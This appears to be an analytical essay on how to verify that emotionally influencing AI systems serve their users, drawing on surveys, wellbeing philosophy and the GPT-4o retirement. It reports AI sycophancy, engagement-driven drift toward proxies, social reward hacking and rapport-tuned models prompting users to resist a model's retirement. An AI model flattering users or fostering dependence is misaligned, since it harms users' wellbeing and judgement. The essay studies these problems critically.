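# Verifying that emotionally influencing AI systems serve the interests of their users

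## Systems that act on emotions and the claim to be verified

Some AI systems try to change how their users feel. A therapy chatbot is meant to lower a patient's anxiety, a companion app offers an affectionate character to talk to, and a coaching app is meant to turn discouragement into effort. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do something similar when they give an upset user a soothing reply. An *emotional intervention* is an output or action that a system chooses in order to change a user's emotional state. Verifying that such interventions serve the user means producing evidence that would persuade someone with no reason to trust the system's maker.

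### From reading emotions to changing them

An emotion is a fairly brief response to something specific, such as anger at a landlord or fear of a test result. A mood lasts longer, for hours or days, and often has no definite object. *Affect* is the general term for both, and psychologists often chart it on two scales, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to aroused.

Software easily misses what an emotion is about. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, object that the usual datasets for emotion recognition sort feelings into a few basic categories and leave out what those feelings are directed at. A system that has only classified a user as angry lacks information it needs, because a sensible reply depends on whether she is angry with a friend, herself or the app.

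Research on machines that recognise, interpret or simulate affect is called *affective computing*, a name from a 1995 paper and a 1997 book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. Much of the field's work has relied on cameras, microphones and skin sensors, with software trained to assign the emotion label a human observer would choose. That label may not match what the person feels. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, work mainly from what the user writes, and the same program that detects a user's distress also writes the reply.

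Some systems only detect emotion, such as a call-centre tool that flags irritated callers. They typically fail by misreading people or prying into their feelings. Other systems provoke emotion as a side effect. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, for example, will favour posts that cause outrage if outrage leads people to click. Ifländer and colleagues cite a recommendation system that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. They stress that such systems were performing as designed and that the harm came from the accumulation of content, which a check on any single item would miss.

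Systems designed to change emotion are the ones that come with a promise somebody can check, but product labels don't determine which systems these are. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a Stanford report that grew out of a workshop with industry and civil society, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Replika and Character.AI are built for companionship, while a general assistant becomes a companion when people use it as one. The AI company Anthropic says that its assistant Claude is not designed for emotional support, yet it has studied the conversations in which people come to Claude for counselling, coaching, company or romantic roleplay. If a model has been trained to soothe, its soothing replies are emotional interventions, however the product is marketed.

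### Who uses them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional purposes depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts the share using them for companionship at 4%. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows a large difference by age, with 20% of adults under 30 getting emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those 65 and over.

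*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". The category includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common of these, reported by 66% of the group, was amusing oneself. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% had turned to one when lonely, or roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users. The two surveys therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

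About as many young Americans ask chatbots for emotional help as receive counselling. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. In the same survey, 19.8% had received professional counselling. Nearly two-thirds of the chatbot users had told nobody about it, so for most of them no parent, doctor or friend is in a position to notice whether it helps.

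In Britain, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular language model users use them for personal and emotional support. Across the whole population, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a third of Britons had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, though only 4% did so daily. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) overstates this finding, since those uses are much broader than therapy.

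Counts of conversations or messages give smaller shares than counts of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026 and classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance. Of those, 12% concerned relationships with a partner, relative or friend, which is about 0.7% of all conversations. For ChatGPT, United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives an older figure of 1.9% of messages on relationships and personal reflection, or more than 45 million messages a day. These small shares don't contradict the surveys, because someone who asks for help with a quarrel twice a year counts fully in a survey but adds only two conversations to a log.

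### One evening, and the loop behind it

Nadia, an invented user, has recently moved to a new city and has just quarrelled with a friend. She opens a support app and types that she is upset. The app, whose maker earns more when she stays, can comfort her and keep her talking, help her prepare to call the friend, or end the session.

Her situation is ordinary. In the Elon poll, 53% of companion users turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 51% agreed that talking to it helped when they were stressed or upset.

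*From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of technologies built to "recognize, analyze, and modulate" emotional states, including stress-sensing wearables and sympathetic chatbots. A system of this kind that also adapts to its users runs in a four-step loop.

The app first infers Nadia's state from her message, the hour and whatever it has stored about her. It estimates that she is distressed, that the friend is the cause and that she is in no danger. This estimate could be wrong, since "upset" could mean anger, shame or loneliness. If it is wrong, every later step responds to a state she is not in.

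Next the app chooses the intervention it predicts will best meet its objective. In a simple app, a clinician may have written the rule ("if distressed, offer a breathing exercise"). In a language model, the tendency comes from training, and possibly nobody wrote it down. The objective might be a mood rating, the length of the session or some blend. Liu and colleagues found that the technologies in their review mostly aimed to reduce negative feelings and increase positive ones. An objective like that favors comforting Nadia over rehearsing an awkward phone call with her, because the rehearsal may well make her feel worse for twenty minutes.

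The app then observes Nadia's next message, the time she spends and perhaps a star rating at the end, but not the call she makes the next day or the state of the friendship in three months. Ending the session yields almost no data, so the app collects the least data about the option that has her leaving the app to get on with her life.

Last, the system learns from the conversation. What it learns may last for the rest of the conversation, go into a stored profile of Nadia, or become training data for the next version that every user will use. If she stayed for forty minutes and left five stars, the system ranks comfort higher. (Training on user feedback has a further problem when the system has already changed the people who give it.) This can happen without anyone at the company having bad motives. The system drifts towards whatever increases the quantity it can measure, which here is a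 *proxy*, or stand-in, for Nadia's interests. *Engagement*, meaning how much and how often a person uses the system, is an especially tempting proxy because it also brings in revenue.

### The claim

The claim that needs verifying, in full, is this:

> This intervention, for this user in this situation, serves the user's interests better than a named alternative.

The claim to be verified is more demanding than "the app helps people", because an app can help on average and still respond wrongly to Nadia tonight. The claim must also specify the situation, because helping her prepare to call the friend looks good after a quarrel about a forgotten birthday but bad if the friend has threatened her. A *user's interests* are what makes the user's life go better for her, which may differ from what she wants or enjoys at the moment. Theories of wellbeing disagree about what makes a life go better.

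The "named alternative", or *comparator*, is what the user would have received instead of the app. It is the easiest part to skip, and a maker who leaves it out can let readers imagine one that favors the app. An hour of comfort from the app is probably better than an hour of lying awake, but it may not be better than ten minutes of preparing for the call, and it may be a poor substitute for a sister who would have picked up the phone.

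The alternatives to which an AI system should be compared also differ from person to person, and a company's own records seldom contain them. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, while others said they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whom its users would otherwise have asked.

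The claim involves three questions. The question of interest is what would be good for Nadia here. The question of aim is what the app, or the company behind it, is trying to bring about. The question of effect is what happens to her as a result, compared with the alternative. Answering the easiest of these does not settle the others.

Even if everyone, including Nadia, agrees that making up with her friend would be good for her, that agreement doesn't show what the app is designed to do. The company can state on its website that reconciling would be good for her and still tune the app to increase minutes of use.

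A good aim does not guarantee a good effect either. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and to avoid *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users when it ought to challenge them. Yet Anthropic's automatic grader found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. One common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, a reply that could end Nadia's friendship. Sycophancy was also twice as frequent when users pushed back (18% against 9%), and the company suspects that the training for empathy is part of the reason. These figures show that a model can fail to behave as its developer intended, but they don't measure what happened to anyone's relationship.

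An app can also have a good effect while aiming at something else. Suppose Nadia is furious, and the app keeps her chatting for two hours because chatting is profitable, so she never sends a message she would have regretted. The effect is good, but the aim was her subscription fee. I think the aim still matters here, although it wouldn't for a drug like aspirin. Aspirin stays the same after the trial is over, whereas the app keeps running its loop, and evidence of a good effect covers only the version and the situations that somebody tested. When Nadia's interests conflict with the maker's revenue, the aim gives some indication of what the app will do.

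Users' own reports may not show whether a system serves their interests. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought such advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Among the companion users in the Elon poll, 77% often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, yet 35% say that their bot at times agrees with them too much and 27% that it at times wants to keep them talking. The wider public is more sceptical. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 39% of US adults thought that using chatbots for loneliness does more to hurt people, and 19% that it does more to help. Ifländer and colleagues count an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognises it as such. That seems necessary if flattery is to count as a harm, but it also lets someone else overrule Nadia's judgement of her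 own evening. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about where protecting adults becomes paternalism.

Even a perfect measurement of an app's emotional effect would not settle whether that effect serves users' interests. Suppose a careful trial shows that an evening with the app halves users' feelings of guilt after a quarrel. Whether this benefits them depends on what the guilt would have led them to do. Nadia's guilt, for example, might have made her pick up the phone. Other unpleasant emotions can be useful too. Liu and colleagues quote the psychologist James Gross on fear that keeps people out of deadly fights and anger that moves them to fight for causes they care about, and they add that sadness may help a person grieve.

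## When a change of feeling is in a person's interest

Whether Nadia would be better off without her guilt depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have disagreed about that since Plato. Verifiers can't wait for the disagreement to end, but they can work out what they would need to check under each of the main answers and see how often the checks coincide.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

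Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself, unlike things such as money, which are good only for what they bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sort theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham judged an experience by its intensity and its duration. Whether a hedonist would want the app to comfort Nadia or help her rehearse the phone call depends on the period over which her feelings are counted. In an invented example, each hour is scored for pleasantness from −10 to 10. An evening of comfort raises Nadia's score by 3 for two hours, a gain of 6. Rehearsing the call lowers it by 3 for twenty minutes, a loss of 1.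 If the friendship then survives and raises her score by half a point for two hours a week, the gain over a year is 52. A hedonist verifier therefore needs to know how Nadia feels over months, and a rating at the end of the session covers almost none of that time.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Tonight Nadia wants comfort, so a theory that counted only present desires would favour giving it to her. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life doesn't help much. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that causes a strong craving every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, but going without it brings severe suffering. An addict would satisfy thousands of extra desires, yet nobody seems to have a reason to start. Adding up satisfied desires would also count it as a benefit when a companion app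 creates a nightly wish to talk and then grants it, which is questionable for the same reason.

Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about how one's life goes overall, or by counting only what a person would want if she knew the facts. The verifier would then ask Nadia what she wants from her friendships in general, preferably before she starts using the app. He would also ask whether she would still want comfort tonight if she learned, for example, that her friend had been in hospital that week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that fulfilling a desire can benefit a person only if she actually has that desire. A designer who gives Nadia something she would want if she were better informed, but doesn't actually want, is therefore no longer relying on a desire theory.

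He is relying on an objective list theory, on which some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. An objective list theorist would check whether Nadia still has her friend in the spring and whether she understands her own part in the quarrel. Critics call such lists elitist, since an item could count as good for someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some theorists therefore prefer a hybrid theory, in which friendship benefits Nadia only if she also wants it or enjoys it.

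London and Heidari (2023) formalize part of this in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a person's situation by what she is able to be and do. Let *Q* be the set of ways of living that Nadia can reach with her present resources and abilities. Let *v* give each of these a separate score for every goal in her considered life plan, such as friendship or work, without combining the scores into a total. One way of living beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Let *M*, her best available lives, be the set of ways of living in *Q* that nothing else in *Q* beats.

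An interaction advances a person's life plan if, afterwards, she can still reach a life at least as good as every life in *M*, and can now reach one that is better than at least one life in *M*. London and Heidari also count an interaction as a meaningful benefit if it improves her basic capabilities, a list of ten from Nussbaum that includes emotions and affiliation. An interaction that improves her options only according to her passing preferences, which they write as *u*, is a weak benefit.

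On this account, an evening of comfort is probably a weak benefit for Nadia, because she prefers it tonight but it leaves her best available lives unchanged. Rehearsing a call she could not otherwise have brought herself to make is a meaningful benefit, because it opens up a life with a better friendship and a job at least as good. If a year of nightly comfort made her too timid to call anyone, she would lose some of her best available lives and gain nothing as good, and London and Heidari would judge the interaction impermissible. But their model describes a single moment and holds *v* fixed, which is a serious limitation here because a system that changes feelings may also change what a person values.

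For an ordinary quarrel, a verifier would check mostly the same things under each account: Nadia's life some months later, her friendship, and her own view of what matters to her. The accounts disagree if Nadia has drifted away from all her friends and is perfectly content with the app. A hedonist may see nothing wrong, and a desire theorist may agree if Nadia no longer wants friends, but an objective list theorist would say that she has lost something.

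### Emotions that are useful and emotions that fit

People do not always want to feel good. *What do people want to feel and why?* sets out an instrumental account of emotion regulation, meaning people's efforts to change what they feel. On this account, people would choose pleasant feelings when the immediate benefits are larger, and useful feelings, even unpleasant ones, when the future benefits are larger. In *Hedonic and instrumental motives in anger regulation*, Tamir, Mitchell and Gross (2008) compare the motive to feel good with the motive to feel what is useful, and argue that people act on both.

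Anger is the most common test case. In *When feeling bad is expected to be good*, Tamir and Ford report two studies in which participants were more likely to try to make themselves angrier before a negotiation when they had a motive to confront the other side. In *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or feelings that do good?*, Tamir and Ford (2012) found that people who wanted more anger or happiness when it was useful, and less when it wasn't, had greater wellbeing. Differences in intelligence or in perceived skill at regulating emotions did not explain the pattern. This is still a correlation, and happy people may find it easier to want the right feeling at the right time. Kalokerinos, Tamir and Kuppens, in *Instrumental motives in negative emotion regulation in daily life*, point out that researchers had rarely studied these motives outside the laboratory. Even so, the results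 count against defining an app's success as a fall in negative emotion.

An emotion can be useful to someone other than the person who feels it. In *Interpersonal instrumental emotion regulation*, Netzer, Van Kleef and Tamir (2015) found that people change others' emotions for their own advantage, even making friends feel bad when they expect to gain by it. A company could likewise make its users lonelier for its own advantage. A verifier should therefore ask whether Nadia's feelings serve her goals or the company's.

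Philosophers have a different standard, called *fit*. An emotion fits its object when the object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one, even if fear of the harmless one keeps someone out of a bad neighbourhood. Fit is to emotion roughly what truth is to belief, and both are separate from usefulness. Nadia's guilt fits if she carelessly forgot her friend's birthday, but not if the friend flew into a rage over nothing. The app has only her side of the story, so it cannot determine which happened, and neither can a verifier who reads only the transcript.

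If Nadia's mother has died, Nadia's grief is fitting because she has lost someone who mattered to her. It is harder to say what use the grief has, though it may help her adjust. An app that made her indifferent within a week would leave her with a feeling that no longer matched her loss, and many people would recoil from that even if she slept better. But fit alone can't settle how much grief is in her interest, because her mother will still be dead in ten years and few people would think Nadia ought to be in the same pain then. A verifier should therefore not count every reduction in grief as a distortion. It would be better to check whether the app helped her bear the loss and talk about it, or only kept her from thinking about it.

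Anger at an injustice can be fitting but useless. Suppose a landlord has kept Nadia's deposit on a false pretext. If she has a good case and a month to file it, her anger is fitting and may prompt her to file, so an app that soothes her tonight could cost her the money. If the deadline has passed, her anger is just as fitting but only keeps her awake. A verifier who cared only about usefulness would then approve of calming her, while one who cared about fit would want her to keep recognizing that she had been wronged, whether or not she calmed down. An app can satisfy both by agreeing that the landlord cheated her and then helping her sleep, but it would not satisfy the second if it calmed her by suggesting that the landlord probably meant well.

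Some fear before an exam is fitting, because the exam matters and the student could fail, but whether the fear is useful depends on the timing. A week beforehand it may drive her to revise, and in the exam hall it may make her forget what she revised. The exam is equally important at both times, so fit alone cannot explain why an app should leave her worried a week before and calm her on the day. Her fear can also be out of proportion, as when she believes that one bad mark will end her career. Correcting that belief makes her fear more fitting, and probably more useful too.

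Verifiers therefore need to record what a user's feeling was about, whether the facts supported it, and what the user then did or failed to do. These are better measures than whether the user feels less bad. Finding out what the user did takes time, and the facts about the friend or the landlord have to come from outside the app.

### The experience machine

If an app could make Nadia feel wonderful for the rest of her life, would that be good for her? In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they find most valuable or enjoyable, such as writing a great novel. The people on it don't know they are on it, and it never breaks down. Nozick thought that choosing such a life would be a great mistake, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and because "plugging into an experience machine limits us to a man-made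 reality."

The experience machine is a problem for hedonists, and for anyone who would judge an app purely by how its users feel, because every mood score taken inside the machine would be excellent. Desire theorists avoid this problem because a person who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating one. Objective list theorists also avoid it if their list includes real achievement or real friendship.

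Hedonists can respond by imagining a more appealing experience machine, whose users make genuine choices and meet each other in a shared virtual world. They can also appeal to *externalism*, the view that facts outside the head help determine the content of an experience, so that really writing a novel and seeming to write one are different experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this second answer is risky for a hedonist, because if outside facts can change the content of an experience without the person noticing, they might equally change its value directly.

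According to the same article, the best reply is that the machine would repel us even if pleasure were the only good. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who throw themselves into novels and friendships because they believe these matter for their own sake. We would therefore have the intuition that reality matters whether or not hedonism is true, which makes that intuition poor evidence against hedonism. But the same reasoning weakens the intuitions behind hedonism in much the same way, because people presumably also have practical reasons to believe that pleasure is good. The article leaves the dispute open, but warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine.

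Companion apps are not experience machines, because Nadia knows that she is talking to software, the conversation really takes place, and she can put down the phone. Verifiers can still use the thought experiment, without settling the philosophy, by asking how much of the benefit would remain if the user had no false beliefs about its source. Comfort from a breathing exercise would remain, but comfort from the user's belief that the app misses her when she is away might not, and a verifier who isn't a hedonist should discount that comfort.

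### Affective self-alienation

Nozick's machine deceives people about the world. Ifländer and colleagues describe a slower process, in which a system changes the person. They call it *affective self-alienation*, meaning that someone's emotional responses gradually drift away from her own history of valuing things and come to reflect the system's influence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

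1. Emotions move people to act, and they also direct attention, so that people notice and ask about the things they have feelings about.
2. A system that responds to a person's feelings over a long period can change what she has feelings about.
3. The new feelings arise in her like any others, and so they seem to her to be her own.
4. To notice that she has stopped caring about something, she would have to rely on her feelings, and these are what the system has changed.
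5. She therefore cannot easily report the loss, and her saying that she is fine is weak evidence that she has lost nothing.

The conclusion holds even when people report their feelings accurately. After a year with the app, Nadia might correctly report that she is cheerful and that a friend's silence no longer bothers her, but she can't report that it used to bother her for a good reason.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and there is little evidence for it. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 391,000 messages in which chatbots showed sycophancy over 70% of the time, but the messages came from users who had already had bad outcomes, and a count of flattering messages does not measure changes in anyone's values. They also cite research in which people who had talked to sycophantic systems became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. This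 is more relevant, but hardening one's attitude to a quarrel is very different from becoming estranged from what one has cared about for a lifetime.

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that the person has no way of finding out. Nadia has old messages, and perhaps a sister who remarks that Nadia never used to forget anyone's birthday. A verifier could gather similar evidence by asking new users what they care about and keeping the answers, talking to people who know them, and asking the users again after a few weeks without the app.

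The argument resembles an older one about *adaptive preferences*, the wishes people trim to fit bad circumstances. A woman who has never had the chance to study may say she doesn't want to, but most of us hesitate to conclude that keeping her out of school did her no harm. Ifländer and colleagues see the same structure in their own case, except that the system acts on feeling itself and doesn't need to go through beliefs, options or social constraints. This difference looks smaller in practice, since an app that flatters Nadia is changing her beliefs about the quarrel, and one that takes up her evenings is changing her options. The comparison also raises an old difficulty. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted too, and we admire her for it. Because both women adapted, we need a view about what is worth wanting to tell their cases apart.

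The argument may prove too much, because friends and novels also reshape our feelings. A person who reads a lot of Tolstoy may come to notice and care about different things, and she will experience the new concerns as her own. If outside influence and a feeling of ownership were enough for alienation, growing up would also count as alienation.

Defenders of the argument can point to differences between Nadia's app and her friends. A friend has needs of her own and sometimes objects, and Nadia's several friends influence her in different directions. The app has nothing at stake and is available at any hour. Unlike a novel such as *Anna Karenina*, it also adjusts to whatever keeps her ratings high. These differences are real, but they are differences of degree, and some don't separate machines from people. A cult leader also isolates his followers and adapts to them. The argument is better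 understood as identifying a bad kind of influence, which some apps and some people may exert.

One proposed test is whether the person would endorse the influence if she understood how it worked. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls for oversight that helps users to recognise dynamics they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". The reader of Tolstoy would easily endorse the book's influence. Nadia might not endorse the app's if she learned that it had grown more soothing each week because soothing kept her subscribed. But a user whom the app had thoroughly reshaped might endorse even that, so the test works best early on, or with an answer the person gave before she started using the app.

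### Three needs and three dilemmas

*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Kirk and colleagues observe that much of this work treats human goals as fixed in advance and independent of the system. But in a long relationship with an AI companion, the conversations themselves shape the user's preferences and perceptions. They use the term *socioaffective alignment* for aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account. The corresponding failure is *social reward hacking*, in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions and so scores well on a short-term target, such as longer conversations, while harming the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. This can happen without the system or the user intending it.

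They take their standard of wellbeing from a psychological theory of three basic needs. *Competence* is mastering something, *autonomy* is making choices that are authentically one's own, and *relatedness* is a sense of belonging and connection. This amounts to a short objective list of what wellbeing consists of, and each need leads to a dilemma within a single user.

Competence raises the conflict between what Nadia wants now and the person she is trying to become. If the app drafts an apology for her, it meets tonight's need, but making her write it herself may leave her better able to write the next one. Kirk and colleagues mention deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles to using the AI, as a way to keep skills from declining. They ask how to weigh present wellbeing against future wellbeing but do not answer.

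Autonomy is difficult to judge because a user's own preferences are not easily separated from the system's influence on them. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so an app that Nadia has grown attached to has more influence over her decisions, including the decision to keep using it. Kirk and colleagues admit that it remains hard to distinguish legitimate changes of preference from undue influence.

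Relatedness involves weighing the value of AI company against the need for other people. A companion may ease Nadia's loneliness in her new city, but it may also make her less satisfied with human friends, who are often busy and sometimes wrong. Since lonely people tend to form stronger attachments to AI, this can become a cycle in which loneliness leads to more use and more use leads to fewer friends.

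Verifiers can use the three needs to decide what to measure, and mood is not one of those needs. They could find out whether Nadia handles quarrels better than before, whether she could stop using the app if she chose, and how often she sees people. But the account provides no way to weigh one need against another, so if the app makes her less lonely and less capable, a verifier who has measured both still can't tell whether it serves her interests. Ifländer and colleagues argue that socioaffective alignment is still about optimising a system for users' wellbeing, when the prior question is which emotional effects should be off limits altogether. Such a limit would spare the verifier some of the weighing, but somebody would have to decide where to set it.

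### The charge of paternalism

Every account so far allows someone to tell Nadia that she is wrong about her own good. A hedonist might hide a painful truth that she would rather know. A desire theorist can appeal to what she would want if she were better informed, and may be wrong about that. Lists of objective goods or basic needs allow this most openly, because the people who drew them up did not consult her. If affective self-alienation is possible, even her sincere protest may be weak evidence about what is good for her.

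Part of the reply is that a theory of wellbeing does not by itself justify interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also a strict liberal view that forbids interfering in their lives. An objective list of goods can include autonomy, in which case overriding Nadia's judgement harms her in one way even when she is mistaken. Measurement is also different from interference, since a verifier can report that an app's users see less of their friends without stopping anyone from using it.

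Designers and regulators do interfere, however. London and Heidari give four conditions under which interfering with a competent adult is justified, and illustrate them with two friends talking on a subway platform. One is so absorbed that she steps onto the downtown train when she meant to go uptown, and the other pulls her off. He is justified because he knows what she would choose by her own considered values, she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice, there is no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm, unlike stopping the whole train, is a small burden compared with taking the wrong train.

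A chatbot will seldom meet the third condition. Nadia's app is already talking with her, so if it has a fact that would change her mind, it can nearly always tell her. That rules out quietly steering her towards the phone call for her own good, but the app can still advise her and disagree with her. The first condition is also hard to meet, because the app's estimate of her values comes from a few weeks of messages. London and Heidari are more comfortable with restrictions that people set for themselves in advance, such as software that blocks drunken emails. Nadia could ask the app on a calm afternoon to end any conversation that runs past midnight, and the app would then be enforcing her own judgement.

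The law can be paternalistic on a larger scale. On 15 July 2026 China brought in rules that forbid human-like AI services to flatter users excessively or to induce emotional dependence. The same day at least two large platforms removed the companions that their users had created, according to 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"). One woman interviewed runs a hotpot restaurant and used to talk to her companion after closing. She had told nobody about the relationship, and her last message to it came back undelivered. The rules ban virtual partners only for minors, so for an adult like her the platforms went further than the ban required. Other users protested that they had no emotional dependence and were defending their intellectual property. The article suggests that they were avoiding the word love. If so, the rules had given them a reason to hide their attachment,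 which a verifier would need to know about.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, and some of its users became very fond of it. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February.

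The protests combined several grievances. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% dependence on it for work. One user wrote that the model "saved me from anxiety and depression". Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who tells a child, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but no more likely, within the margin of error, to express grief. The complaint about paternalism therefore seems to have been partly independent of the attachment.

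In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Both Lai's sample (381 accounts) and Wu's (6,270) consist of people who cared enough to post, so neither represents users who were relieved or hardly noticed.

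Whether the withdrawal was in the attached users' interest depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would weigh their distress, which was plainly real, against their feelings over the following year, which neither study measured. Judged by their desires at the time, the withdrawal was against their interest. It is less clear what they would have wanted with full information, because OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering people too much, and some users might have wanted to know how much of the warmth was flattery. An objective list theorist would ask whether they went back to their friends or just lost their only source of support. The answer also depends on what the old model is compared with. OpenAI offered these users a newer model in its place, and they complained that it was no substitute.

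*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protests as grief over a broken attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss", but grief can be a reasonable response to losing something of value. A person who slept better because of nightly conversations with GPT-4o had lost something of value, whatever GPT-4o was. Her grief would be less reasonable if she believed that the model had loved her and died. Many posts probably express both kinds of grief, and a verifier would have to separate them user by user.

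The same paper reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This is the starkest form of the self-alienation argument, and it shows how the argument can go wrong. If users' contentment and protests are both dismissed because the model may have shaped them, no user's testimony could ever count in the model's favour. The possibility of such influence is a good reason to seek evidence beyond what users say, but not to assume that this evidence would contradict them.

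By London and Heidari's conditions, OpenAI's record is mixed. The retirement notice gave mainly commercial and technical reasons: usage had shifted to newer models, which now offered more warmth and more control over style. Retiring a little-used product for those reasons doesn't overrule users for their own good. But OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. And from September 2025, as Wu recounts, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked. That is paternalism in the strict sense, and it has trouble meeting the third condition, since the system could have explained the concern and asked the user first. A user grieving for her dog could have answered, though there might be no time to ask someone in a suicidal crisis.

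Two weeks' notice also looks short for people who had come to rely on the model, though OpenAI could reply that the first removal had warned them six months earlier. The promised continuity did not last. Feedback about warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as gone by 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users had already started to build their own versions of GPT-4o. In October one campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that people could run it themselves, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Publishing the weights would completely answer the charge of paternalism, but it would also leave the most attached users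 alone with the old model, with no way for OpenAI to correct it later.

Nobody appears to have followed a group of attached users from before the withdrawal to some months after it, recording their moods, friendships and own view of the change. Companies will have more chances to run such a study. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, found its fans mourning it and complaining that the replacement was worse.

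## When the system changes the preferences it is judged by

The users who mourned GPT-4o presumably weren't that attached to it when they first opened ChatGPT. They came to think more highly of it over months of conversation. Their approval is therefore questionable evidence that the model served them, and training a model on approval is risky.

### What training on approval takes for granted

Developers commonly train a chatbot on approval in two stages. They first collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, and use them to build a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly a person would rate any reply. Then they adjust the chatbot by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error, to make its replies score as highly as possible on the reward model. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

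A reward model gives one score to each reply in each situation, which makes sense only if the rater's standards don't change while the chatbot is in use. Kirk and colleagues question this assumption of fixed goals. Personalising the chatbot doesn't remove this assumption. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers for a user, and so treats them as fixed too.

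For many tasks, it does no harm to assume that a system leaves its users' preferences unchanged. Looking up a train, for example, doesn't change what someone wants from a timetable. But an emotional intervention is meant to change the state of the person who will give the next rating. After Nadia's app comforts her about the quarrel, she is calmer than when she opened it, and perhaps fonder of it. Her five-star rating could mean that the app met the standards she already had or that it changed them.

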